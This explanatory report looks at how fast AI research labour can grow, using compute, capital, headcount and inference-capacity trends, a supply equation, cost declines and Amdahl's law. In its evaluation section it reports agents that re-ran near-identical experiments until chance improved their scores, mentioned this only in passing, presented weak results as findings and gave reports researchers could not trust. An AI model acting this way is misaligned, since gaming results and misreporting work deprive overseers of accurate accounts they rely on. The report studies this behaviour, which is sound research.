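# AI research labour as an input to AI progress: how fast it can grow and whether it has broken past trends

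## The inputs to AI progress and how fast they have grown

AI research labour is the AI research and engineering that AI systems do, such as writing code for experiments, running them, debugging them and proposing new ones. It is measured in the hours of skilled human work it replaces. Until recently, people did nearly all AI research and engineering, so the amount of this work grew about as fast as companies could hire. The other inputs to AI progress, money and computer chips, have also grown fast for years, on fairly steady trends that forecasters extrapolate. AI research labour depends on the number of chips, how efficiently they run and how capable the models are, so it could grow much faster or slower than a human workforce.

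### What money, chips and researchers contribute

Companies improve AI by using more computing power and by finding better methods. During training, chips adjust billions of numbers inside an AI model until it predicts its data well. A larger training run usually produces a more capable model. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the computing power, or compute, that went into the most notable models grew 4.1-fold a year from 2010. Most of that growth came from larger machines, which by 2025 held more than 100,000 chips and drew as much power as a medium-sized city. Companies also use chips to run finished models for customers and to run experiments that test new ideas. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* concludes from media reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments.

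Researchers develop the methods, and better methods yield a more capable model from the same chips. Developers pay for both, but they spend more on compute. Awesome Capital's *Compute costs more than talent in AI* (2026) reproduces Epoch AI estimates that compute made up 57% to 70% of all spending in 2025 at Anthropic and at the Chinese developers Minimax and Z.ai. Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 show $8.9 billion for compute and infrastructure and $3.2 billion for personnel, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), although much of that compute was used to serve customers.

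The largest sums come from the cloud companies that build data centres. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together made just over $200 billion of capital investments in 2024 (Goldman, 2026, *Big Tech hyperscalers will spend $700 billion on AI infrastructure this year*) and about $410 billion in 2025 (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). By October 2026, their plans for that year were about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta, or about $740 billion in total (Fortune, 2026, *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*).

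The best current estimate for chips is in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Staff numbers are rougher. Anthropic grew from about 940 people at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 at the end of September 2026, a growth rate of about 2.7-fold a year. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* has estimates for three laboratories, and gives a range for OpenAI because market researchers and journalists disagree about its size.

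| Input | Growth per year | Basis | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta | about 1.8× | 2025 total against 2026 plans | Tom's Hardware; Fortune |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | about 2.5× | since 2024 (roughly 6× in 2023) | Epoch AI |
| Anthropic headcount | about 2.7× | end of 2024 to September 2026 | EconoTimes |
| OpenAI headcount | 1.7× to 2× | estimates from two kinds of source | *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* |
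| Google DeepMind headcount | 1.4× | estimate | *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* |

The headcounts include all employees, even salespeople, so they are only a proxy for the number of researchers. They are also not strictly comparable between companies. Epoch AI's *AI Companies* explains that many OpenAI employees do support work that Google may assign to staff outside its AI division.

Individual laboratories can increase their spending on compute faster than the industry as a whole for a while. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending had been growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, and Anthropic's reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Part of this growth comes from the laboratories' rising share of the world's chips, which cannot keep rising indefinitely.

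### The argument from smooth inputs

If the inputs to AI progress grow steadily, we might expect the output to do the same. *Epoch impact report 2025* describes a study in which Epoch AI applied this reasoning for Google DeepMind. The researchers extended the trends in compute, electric power and data to 2030, looked for bottlenecks, judged that each could be overcome, and estimated how well AI would perform in software engineering, mathematics, molecular biology and weather prediction.

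Steady inputs do not guarantee steady progress. One clever method might turn the same chips into a far more powerful system within weeks. In *Takeoff speeds*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2018) gave the best-known reason to doubt such a leap. He argued that a slightly worse version of an invention is easier to build than the invention itself, so when many groups are searching, one of them will probably build the worse version first. An AI slightly worse than a world-changing one would already change the world a great deal, so the strongest systems would arrive in an economy that weaker ones had transformed.

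"Takeoff" here means the period in which AI comes to drive rapid growth. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano calls it slow if the economy doubles over some four-year interval before it doubles over any one-year interval. Even a slow takeoff would therefore be fast by current standards, since a four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, several times the world economy's current rate. Early in a 2021 debate about the post, Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed its claim that a slower takeoff means faster progress, because more of the change comes before the most powerful systems exist. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* uses the face of Mount Everest to illustrate that a continuous rise can still be very steep. It reviews a forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them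 in about three years.

Christiano's argument assumes that partial versions of an invention are useful, but some inventions do little until they are complete. The research project AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps in the history of technology and measured each by how many years the earlier trend would have taken to produce the same advance. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports on 37 technological trends. Ten events, including the first nuclear weapons, clearly brought more than a century of progress at once, and another five brought between ten and a hundred years. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) counts a total of 53 smaller or less certain events. These cases show that progress tends to be smooth but has real exceptions. The tally probably overstates how often an ordinary technology jumps, because the project examined technologies that people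 already suspected of doing so.

### Why the old inputs change slowly

Hiring is slow because training a researcher takes years and new colleagues need attention from existing ones. Even the most eager employers have grown at a limited rate. Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* reports that during 2023 Anthropic grew about 3.5-fold, from 85 people to 300, and OpenAI roughly doubled, from 375 to 770. In March 2026 Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that OpenAI planned to grow from about 4,500 people to about 8,000. Much of this hiring moves researchers between companies, which adds nobody to the field as a whole. Palazzolo's *OpenAI* notes that many of the company's technical staff came from Google, Nvidia and Meta.

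Spending takes time to turn into computing power. An AI chip consists of a processor, stacks of very fast memory and the packaging that joins them, and different plants make each part. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, packaging and memory held back production in 2025, while processors did not. Even a buyer with unlimited money would have had to wait for the packaging and memory plants to expand. Some of the money also goes into data-centre leases and power contracts for future capacity, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), so it adds computing power only later.

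Finance can grow faster, and it has. S&P Global (2026) put the 2026 spending plans of Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft at $495 billion, 61% above 2025 and six times the 2020 level. Growth between 2020 and 2025 was therefore only about 30% a year, so spending growth has accelerated. As of June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page projected that capital spending at five large technology companies would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Beyond that point, they would have to borrow or draw on savings. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Anthropic has committed to buy roughly $800 billion of compute and holds $131 billion. Yet Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), which uses Anthropic as its test case, concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Financing limits seem more likely to slow spending growth over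 several years than to stop it.

### Labour that need not wait for hiring

A trained AI model is a computer file. Copying it takes minutes, and every copy starts with the same skills as the original. A company that wants more AI workers needs chips to run them on, and it can move chips it already has from other uses in a day. It can also improve every copy at once by installing a better model, something it cannot do with a human workforce.

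OpenAI (2026) reported that before June 2026, coding agents (AI programs that carry out long software tasks with little supervision) ran for fewer total hours across its research organisation than people worked. By mid-August, the agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. The median researcher by agent use was then using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that this kind of spending had recently been doubling about every month.

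An hour of an agent's running time may be worth much more or much less than an hour of a skilled person's work, so these numbers do not directly measure AI research labour. The pace also cannot last, because doubling every month means growing 4,096-fold in a year. The world's capacity to run agents has grown far more slowly than that, though faster than raw computing power. Still, OpenAI's agents went from less than one workday per human workday to three in about the time a company needs to fill a vacancy.

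### The vocabulary

*Research input* is everything that goes into finding better ways to build AI. It consists of human labour, AI labour and *experiment compute*, the computing power researchers use to test ideas. It does not include the chips that train the final model. *Inference compute* is the computing power that runs trained models, including those that do research.

*Software efficiency* is how much capability a given amount of computing power yields. If a new method reaches last year's test score with half the compute, software efficiency has doubled. *Returns to research* are the percentage by which software efficiency grows when the total research input accumulated so far grows by 1%. If that 1% increase raises software efficiency by 0.5%, the returns are 0.5.

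*Uplift* is the change in a person's or team's output, or in the time they take, when they have access to AI. It matters which task the uplift refers to, because a large uplift on one task may barely speed up the whole job. A food processor, for example, may halve the time a cook spends chopping but bring dinner forward by only five minutes. The *progress multiplier* covers AI research as a whole. It is how many times faster AI research advances with AI labour than it would without. At a multiplier of 2, advances that would have taken a year take six months.

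How far extra labour raises the multiplier depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily one input can replace another. It is high for butter and margarine but low for bakers and ovens, because extra bakers add little bread when there is only one oven. When it is below 1, the scarcer input limits output. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that it completes half the time. It succeeds less often on longer tasks.

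### Three trends that could break

A *trend break* is a lasting change in a growth rate, or a sudden change in level, that is larger than past variation explains. AI labour, total research input and the pace of progress could each break from trend, but a break in one need not bring a break in the next. If a laboratory has 100 researchers and AI labour worth one more, and the AI labour grows tenfold every year, total labour barely rises in the first year, from 101 to 110, which is less than ordinary hiring would add. It then reaches 200 in the second year and 1,100 in the third.

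Even 1,100 workers' worth of labour would not multiply the research input by eleven, because that input also includes experiment compute, and the supply of chips grows at its own rate. The pace of progress may also stay on its past trend while the research input rises sharply, if the easy ideas are running out. Or it may quicken for reasons unrelated to AI labour, such as a burst of spending on training.

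A jump in level and a change in growth rate have very different consequences. Suppose software efficiency doubles every year, giving 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. If a single discovery adds one extra doubling in the second year, the series becomes 1, 2, 8, 16 and 32, which stays one year ahead of the old path. If instead the yearly growth changes permanently from doubling to quadrupling in the second year, the series becomes 1, 2, 8, 32 and 128, and the lead widens every year. The third number is 8 in both cases, so you cannot tell from one unusual year which kind of break has happened. The AI Impacts tally is about jumps, while Christiano's test is about growth rates.

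The median OpenAI researcher spent around $150 a day on agents from June into July 2026, and then spending climbed to about $600 a day by late August. Willison (2026) guesses that staff had just gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, part of the rise was a jump that came with one model, and the monthly doubling that Epoch AI fitted to OpenAI's spending would overstate the lasting growth rate.

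## What sets the supply of AI research labour

Three quantities set the supply of AI research labour, and one equation relates them:

*hours of AI research labour = inference capacity × research share ÷ compute per hour of work*

Each hour is an hour of skilled human work that the AI replaces, however long the AI takes to do it. *Inference capacity* is the inference compute available over a period such as a week. The *research share* is the fraction of that capacity used for AI research and engineering. *Compute per hour of work* is the compute a model uses to do one such hour of work at the quality the research requires. Work below that quality doesn't count, even if it takes little compute, because someone would have to redo it.

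Tokens are a convenient unit for compute because models read and write text one token at a time. A token averages about three quarters of a word. Suppose a laboratory's chips can produce 10 trillion tokens a week and it uses 5% of them, or 500 billion, for research. If the model needs 500,000 tokens to do work that would take a person an hour, the laboratory gets a million hours of work a week, as much as 25,000 people working 40 hours each. If a better method halves the tokens needed for each hour of work, the same chips supply twice as much labour.

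### An estimate for OpenAI

Epoch AI used this kind of calculation to estimate how many "digital workers" OpenAI could run in about September 2025, when its main model was GPT-5. Based on press reports, it estimated that OpenAI had chips equivalent to 1.1 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. About 44% of them ran trained models, and the rest did training and experiments. The chips running trained models could perform roughly 10²⁵ arithmetic operations a day. GPT-5 probably needs between 100 billion and 600 billion operations for each token, so these chips could produce between 10 trillion and 100 trillion tokens a day. A separate estimate, based on the number of messages ChatGPT sends, was about 20 trillion. Epoch AI's final median estimate was 19 trillion tokens a day.

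Converting a token count into a number of workers is harder. People think at around 380 words a minute, which makes about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. At that rate, OpenAI had the equivalent of 80 million digital workers. But a token of GPT-5's output may be worth less than a token of human thought. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has timed skilled people on software tasks and given the same tasks to models. GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens on tasks that took people an hour, which implies between 2.4 million and 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined the two methods and estimated 7 million workers, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

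The interval is so wide largely because compute per hour of work is hard to estimate. It also varies by task. For example, GPT-5 translates a text with far fewer tokens than it would take to write out a person's thoughts while translating it. The estimate covers only tasks that GPT-5 could do, so 7 million digital workers could not have replaced 7 million employees.

It also covers all of OpenAI's inference, including inference for customers. If the company had used 1% of this capacity for research, it would have had 70,000 digital workers on the research tasks that GPT-5 could handle, with an uncertainty range of 4,000 to 3 million. Epoch AI puts the total staff of the leading AI laboratories at about 10,000. Even a small share of the capacity could therefore supply a lot of labour compared with the human workforce, but only for the tasks the model can handle.

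### How fast capacity is growing

The world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, counting all AI chips sold to date, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Epoch AI, November 2026). The raw computing power of the same chips grew only 2.6-fold.

The two figures differ because memory and the connections between chips often limit agents more than arithmetic does. To write each token, a chip has to read the model's numbers from memory, along with stored notes on all the text so far. An agent that works for hours on a large program builds up a lot of text. According to SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, long conversations strain the fast memory next to the processor, so operators have to move some of the notes to slower memory or to disks. Large models also run on many chips at once, which have to exchange data quickly. A chip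 with more memory and better connections can therefore run more agents even if it does no more arithmetic per second.

Li's estimate accounts for this with an index from his *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026), which compares chips by their memory and the communication between them as well as by their arithmetic speed. Combining the index with sales data gives the total capacity. This capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold, so a unit of computing power could run about 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier. Newer chips account for most of this gain, and Li expects the 4.6-fold pace to slow. One generation of chips with much better memory can raise growth for a single year without the faster growth continuing.

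Capacity also depends on how fast each agent has to work, because a chip can run more agents at once if each writes more slowly. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and hardware, replays the work of real coding agents on a system to find the most agents the system can run while each meets set speed targets. Its main measure is the number of agents per megawatt. A laboratory might let its own research agents run more slowly than customers would tolerate, which would give it more labour from the same chips but a longer wait for each result.

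Future chips could support far more agents. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) used projected shipments of the fast memory that limits chip production to estimate how many chips could be made from 2025 through 2027 and how many agents those chips could run. Stewart (2026) reports their estimate in *The Epoch Brief* as between 30 million and 170 million agents running at once on the most capable models. If the agents ran nonstop, they would run for as many hours a week as 140 million to 720 million full-time employees work, but this comparison does not measure how much labour they would supply. Li and Bye warn that delays in building data centres could leave some of the chips idle for a time.

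All of these figures are for the world as a whole, and a single laboratory's capacity can grow faster or slower.

### How far the research share can rise

The share of inference capacity used for research can change within a day, faster than any other term in the equation, but it cannot exceed 100%. A laboratory that starts at 5% can double its share four times, to 80%, and then has little capacity left to reassign. A rising share can therefore produce a short period of growth, but not a lasting trend.

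Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents doubled monthly, which looks like such a burst. World capacity that grows 4.6-fold a year grows less than 14% a month, so new chips can explain only a small part of the rise. Most of it must have come from a larger research share or from a switch to models with a higher price per token. A larger share would mean more labour, but a higher price might reflect either more computing power per token or only a larger margin on OpenAI's newest model.

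### The falling cost of a fixed capability

The remaining quantity, compute per hour of work, is the hardest to observe. AI companies rarely publish how much computing power their models use, so researchers look at prices instead.

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, for example, OpenAI's o3 could correctly answer 75% of the questions on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science at an average cost of 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for four hundredths of a cent a question, about 725 times less.

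The cost of reaching a given score fell 16-fold to 19-fold a year in mathematics, but only 7-fold to 10-fold in games. It falls at a rate of 75-fold a year when a model has just reached a new score, and at 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that a company can briefly charge extra for an ability that nobody else offers, until competitors catch up. If so, part of the early fall comes from a shrinking profit margin rather than a saving in computing power. In a comment on the article, Nils Lehr pointed out that AI companies make large losses, so investors may also be paying for some of the decline.

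Other methods give much slower declines. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models and adjusted them for quality using test scores. Adjusted prices fell by about half each year over 2025 and 2026, while unadjusted prices fell by only about 10% a year. One reason for the gap with the 13-fold figure is that Roodman and Bye track the price of the cheapest model that reaches a given score, which falls faster than the average price across the market that Zhu's index reflects.

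Zhu's index is also sensitive to the choice of tests. Some test questions leak into models' training data, which makes scores unreliable. When Zhu left out the suspect tests, the ranking of the models hardly changed, but the estimated price trend shifted by a factor of about 1.6 a year. Tests that rank models well can therefore still give a poor estimate of how fast prices fall.

The price of a completed task did not fall over the period Zhu could measure. Many newer models are "reasoning" models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. They used more tokens per task, which outweighed the lower price of each token.

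The 13-fold fall and the flat price per task can both be true. Once a model can write a certain kind of test script, a laboratory can give that job to cheaper and cheaper models, so the cost of the job falls steeply. But if researchers always use the best model available and give it harder tasks as it improves, the compute used for each hour of work may stay level or rise.

### Why the two growth figures cannot be multiplied

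The 4.6-fold rise in capacity and the 13-fold fall in cost both include the same improvement, so multiplying them to get 60-fold annual growth in the supply of labour counts that improvement twice.

Suppose a chipmaker replaces its old chip with one that does twice as much work for the same price, and sells as many as before. Total capacity doubles, and the cost of each task halves. The new chips can do twice as many tasks as the old ones. Multiplying the two changes to get a fourfold increase would count the same improvement twice.

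Profit margins cause a separate error. If a company cuts its price per task to match a competitor, each chip still completes as many tasks as before, so the supply of labour from a laboratory's own chips hasn't changed.

The supply equation needs only the part of the price decline that comes from doing the same work with less computing. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given level of performance falls 5-fold to 10-fold a year in total. To remove the effect of profit margins, it looks only at models that anyone may download and run, which many companies compete to offer. Dividing by the fall in hardware prices then leaves about a 3-fold gain a year from better algorithms, which, for example, let smaller models perform as well as larger ones did.

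The figure of 3 is still rough. Some double counting remains if the correction for hardware misses some of the gains from better memory, which Li's index includes. The paper also cites widely varying earlier estimates, in which the cost of solving competition mathematics problems fell 24.5-fold a year for one set and only 3.2-fold a year for a harder set. The cost of AI research tasks may have fallen at a different rate from either.

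### A worked example

The equation only multiplies and divides, so the growth factors combine the same way. The table shows one year at an imaginary laboratory whose capacity grows at the rate Li estimates for the world and whose research share doubles from 5% to 10%. In one case, better algorithms cut the compute per hour of work to a third, as in *The Price of Progress*. In the other, the laboratory moves to better models that need twice as much compute per hour of work.

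| | Same quality, better algorithms | Better models that need more compute |
|---|---|---|
| Inference capacity | 4.6× | 4.6× |
| Research share | 2× | 2× |
| Compute per hour of work | falls to a third | doubles |
| Supply of AI labour | 4.6 × 2 × 3 = about 28× | 4.6 × 2 ÷ 2 = 4.6× |

The chips and the research share are the same in both cases, so the sixfold difference comes entirely from the compute per hour of work, which also has the weakest evidence.

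The high figure would be hard to repeat. If the research share stays at 10% in the second year and the other trends continue, supply grows about 14-fold with better algorithms. With better models that need twice the compute again, it grows only 2.3-fold, which is slower than Anthropic's recent growth in staff. So AI labour does not necessarily grow faster than a human workforce, even when chips are plentiful.

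A count of hours also leaves out part of what the laboratory gains from the better models. It gets fewer hours for its money, but these models may do research that the older ones could not do at all, and the laboratory might prefer one hour of that research to six hours of routine coding.

### When a model crosses a quality threshold

The equation covers only work "at the quality the research requires". If no model can do some kind of task at this quality, the supply of AI labour for that task is zero, however much computing power is available. When a new model reaches this quality, the supply can jump, because the chips to run it are already installed.

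A new model could greatly increase the supply of AI research labour even without extra chips. A laboratory that already runs 50,000 agents on routine coding could replace the model behind all of them in a day. If the new model can also design experiments, the laboratory would then have up to 50,000 agents able to do so.

Whether this happens depends partly on how sharp the threshold is. Many research tasks come with a test of whether the result is right, such as checking that a program runs faster than before. A model that succeeds in 5% of its attempts is already useful for such tasks, because it can keep trying until it passes the test, which takes 20 attempts on average. At a success rate of 50%, it needs two. The compute per completed task therefore falls tenfold, but gradually, as the model becomes more reliable, and the supply of research labour for these tasks grows smoothly from an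 early stage.

The threshold is sharper when mistakes are hard to notice and a task has many steps. If a task has 100 steps and one error ruins it, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes the whole task 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds 90% of the time. A modest improvement in reliability can therefore turn a model that needs constant checking into one that can work unsupervised. But research consists of many kinds of task with different numbers of steps, and models will reach the required quality on some years before others. These separate jumps add up to a fairly smooth curve, unless one model passes many thresholds at once.

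Recent tests suggest that models have not yet reached the most demanding thresholds. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave six models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its own work. None met the standard it expects of its employees, despite an unusually large gain in general ability. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Fable 5.2 scored 174 on an index that combines many tests, which beat the previous record of 169 and was above the recent trend. In October, Stewart summarised the results of InnovationEval, a test of whether leading models can automate AI research and development, as "not yet". Models already do a great deal of research work, but by late 2026 they had not made the jump to agents that can take over a whole research job.

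Demand from paying customers would also slow a jump. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) found that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. Laboratories therefore have few idle chips, and moving busy ones to research means turning customers away. Stewart puts Anthropic's revenue at $65 billion a year, while the company was spending nearly $40 billion a year on compute and infrastructure. That is an average of more than $1.60 in revenue for each dollar spent, and the figure is higher for the chips that serve customers, because some of the spending goes to training and experiments. A new model that is much better at research is probably also much better at work that customers pay for, so it would increase the revenue lost by keeping chips for research.

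Competition for chips limits how much AI labour a laboratory wants to use, but a determined laboratory could still use more. The chips that serve customers are a large reserve, and a laboratory might give up the revenue from them for a few months if it believed extra research would put it far ahead of its competitors. It could also delay the release of a new model and use it only internally, on the chips it already reserves for research.

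The most capable models also need the most computing power, which limits how many agents can run. According to Stewart's summary, the chips shipped through 2027 could run 30 million to 60 million agents on Claude Fable 5, but 1.9 billion on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper and less capable Chinese model. That is some 30 to 60 times as many. The first model to cross a capability threshold is likely to be expensive, so the initial jump in labour supply would be much smaller than a count based on cheap models suggests.

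That cost would probably fall quickly. At the initial rate Roodman and Bye found, the price of a new capability falls by two thirds in the first three months and by almost nine tenths within six. Part of that fall is the loss of an early premium that a laboratory running its own model never pays, so the laboratory's costs would start below the market price and fall more slowly. Together, these limits make a steep rise over several months more likely than an overnight jump, and more likely in one kind of research work than in all kinds at once.

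### Whether AI labour is only compute under another name

A sceptic may object that AI research labour is just another way to spend a computing budget, not a new input. AI workers run on chips that companies buy, and forecasters have tracked both chips and spending for years. On this view, there is no reason to expect AI research labour to break the old trends.

The objection is right about inference capacity, because more chips cost more money and better chips come from the same industry that supplied the earlier growth. It is partly right about the research share. A company can raise that share without new chips, but only by taking chips away from paying customers or from experiments.

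Compute per hour of work depends mostly on algorithms and on what the models can do, so it can change while the number of chips stays the same. Measured in doublings, so that the contributions add up, the 28-fold growth in the worked example comes to 4.8. More raw computing power contributes 1.4 of these, chips that run agents better 0.8, the larger research share 1.0, and better algorithms 1.6. Hardware therefore accounts for less than half of the growth. In the case where models need more compute per hour of work, that increase cancels out the larger research share, and all of the net growth comes from chips.

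A count of chips alone is a poor guide to the supply of AI labour, as the estimate for OpenAI shows. Some earlier estimates divided a company's computing power by that of a human brain, which Epoch AI takes to be about 10¹⁵ operations a second. For OpenAI in 2025, this method gives about 100,000 workers, while a calculation based on the tokens that GPT-5 actually uses gives 7 million. Both start from the same chips, but they differ by a factor of about 70 because they assume different amounts of work per unit of computing.

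Making a model more capable also takes chips, because companies use enormous amounts of computing power for training. But they pay for the training only once, and can then get better work from every chip that can run the new model, including those bought years earlier. If a company spent the training money on more chips instead and kept its old model, it would get more hours of the old kind of work, but none of the work that only the new model can do.

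A company can now turn part of its computing budget into labour, at a rate that changes with each new model. According to Epoch AI, an hour-long debugging task might cost $50 to $100 in an engineer's pay, but cost $1 to $10 with GPT-5 when the model could do it. AI workers could also improve this rate by finding more efficient algorithms. If they found algorithms that do the same work with a third of the computing, each chip the company already owns would supply three times as many hours of labour.

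## How AI labour speeds up research when people still do part of it

A laboratory with millions of hours of AI labour still needs people for the work AI does badly. The time this work takes limits how much the whole project can speed up.

### A research project step by step

Suppose a team suspects that its training data contain too many near-copies of the same text. It first decides whether the question is worth investigating. Then it designs an experiment, choosing what counts as a near-copy, how many small models to train with and without them, and which tests to use for the comparison. Someone writes the code that removes the copies, starts the training runs, watches them and fixes whatever breaks. When the runs finish, the team works out whether the difference in scores is due to chance, and decides whether to change the data for the company's next large model.

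AI does best in the middle of this sequence. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to a leading AI conference. An agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to write a paper on each question, with $3,000 to spend on the model, plus extra chips for experiments. The agents did all the coding, running and debugging without human help, but the human researchers graded the agents' papers and rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

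The agents did worse at design, interpretation and decisions. They proposed directions much like those the authors had taken, but tested them on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. When AI reviewers pointed out flaws, the agents mostly added caveats. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, never fundamentally changed course after that, and left more than half of their model budget unspent.

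Epoch AI's InnovationEval test, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), exposed similar problems. Two models each got 3,000 hours of chip time to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper they had never seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, after adjusting for the extra training time its method needed. Claude Fable 5 achieved none of it. It repeated nearly identical runs until chance produced better scores, and its write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing. Newer models that had probably seen the paper during training still failed to match its result fully, so carrying out a known idea can be hard for them too.

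Even within engineering, the results are uneven. OpenAI's agents succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*).

People still supply most of the ideas, though this may be changing. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) summarises interviews in which OpenAI staff attributed a sample of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra to people. For the later GPT-6.2 Astra, they said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped generate key insights about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. OpenAI says in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

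### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out a limit on how much faster a program can run on many processors at once. The same reasoning applies to research. Let *f* be the share of a project's time that AI affects, and *s* the number of times faster that part becomes. If the project used to take one unit of time, the unaffected part still takes 1 − *f* and the affected part now takes *f*/*s*, so:

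*speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f/s)*

If AI makes 40% of the work ten times faster, the project takes 0.6 + 0.04 = 0.64 of its old time, so it runs about 1.6 times as fast. If the share is 90%, the time falls to 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.19, and the project runs about 5.3 times as fast. The table adds further cases, including AI that makes its part a hundred times faster.

| Share of time AI affects | Speed-up if that part is 10× faster | Speed-up if that part is 100× faster |
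|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 17 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 |

When AI helps only with tasks that take up 40% of research time, making it ten times better at them barely helps, because the other 60% of the work takes as long as before. Even infinitely fast AI would speed up the research by a factor of only 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.7. At that stage, a laboratory gains far more from AI that can do new kinds of task than from AI that does the old ones faster.

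The last tasks left to people matter most because they come to take up nearly all of the remaining time. If a project used to take 100 days and AI does 90 days' worth of the work 100 times faster, the project now takes 10.9 days, 10 of which are human work. If AI then takes over half of that human work, the project takes about 6 days. Saving those five days would have shortened the original project by only about 5%, but now it makes research 1.8 times faster. If AI takes over the other half as well, the project takes one day.

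Steady progress in automation can therefore sharply increase the speed of research. In the right-hand column, raising the automated share from 80% to 90% roughly doubles the speed-up, and raising it from 90% to 100% multiplies it by eleven. But the share may not grow steadily. The tasks that people still do are likely to be the hardest to automate, so a laboratory could spend a long time at 90%.

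The share also depends on whether it is measured in researchers' working hours or in calendar time. The share of working hours shows how much more each person can get done, while the share of calendar time shows how much sooner a project ends. Days spent waiting for chips to finish an experiment count as unaffected calendar time, however many agents the laboratory runs.

### Failed attempts and review

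Amdahl's law assumes that AI's work is usable, but some attempts fail, and someone has to find out which. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI estimates that between March and October 2026 its agents' success rate without human help rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The mix of tasks also changed, so part of the improvement may come from researchers learning what to delegate.

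A researcher might give an AI agent a task that would take three hours by hand and whose result takes 18 minutes to check. If the agent fails, the researcher does the task from scratch. At a success rate of 23%, the researcher spends 2.6 hours on average, which saves 23 minutes. At 46%, the average falls to 1.9 hours and the saving rises to 65 minutes. Doubling the success rate nearly triples the saving because the checking time stays the same. If checking took an hour and a half, delegating would waste time even at 46%. Delegating saves time only when the success rate is higher than the checking time divided by the time the task takes by hand.

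These figures are somewhat pessimistic, since a hint from a researcher can often get a failing agent to succeed. The Rundown AI reports that in OpenAI's September figures, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed human intervention. But the calculation also assumes that the check catches every failure. Owen and Bye found that they couldn't trust the agents' reports and had to check every result, which makes AI less useful for research.

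The time people spend reviewing AI's work adds a term to Amdahl's law. Suppose AI does 90% of a project ten times faster and people do the other 10% at the old speed, but checking the AI's work takes people another 10% of the project's original time. The project then takes 0.1 + 0.09 + 0.1 = 0.29 of its original time, and review has cut the speed-up from 5.3 to 3.4. Even with infinitely fast AI, review lowers the maximum speed-up from 10 to 5. Review becomes one of the last human tasks, and it grows with the amount of work that AI produces.

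AI can do some of the reviewing. In *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026), agents from 35 laboratories wrote studies and reviewed one another's work for twelve weeks. They checked studies reliably when they ran the code behind them, but they produced few new ideas. In the first laboratory, 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication. Rerunning the code can show whether a number is right, but someone still has to judge whether the experiment answers the question.

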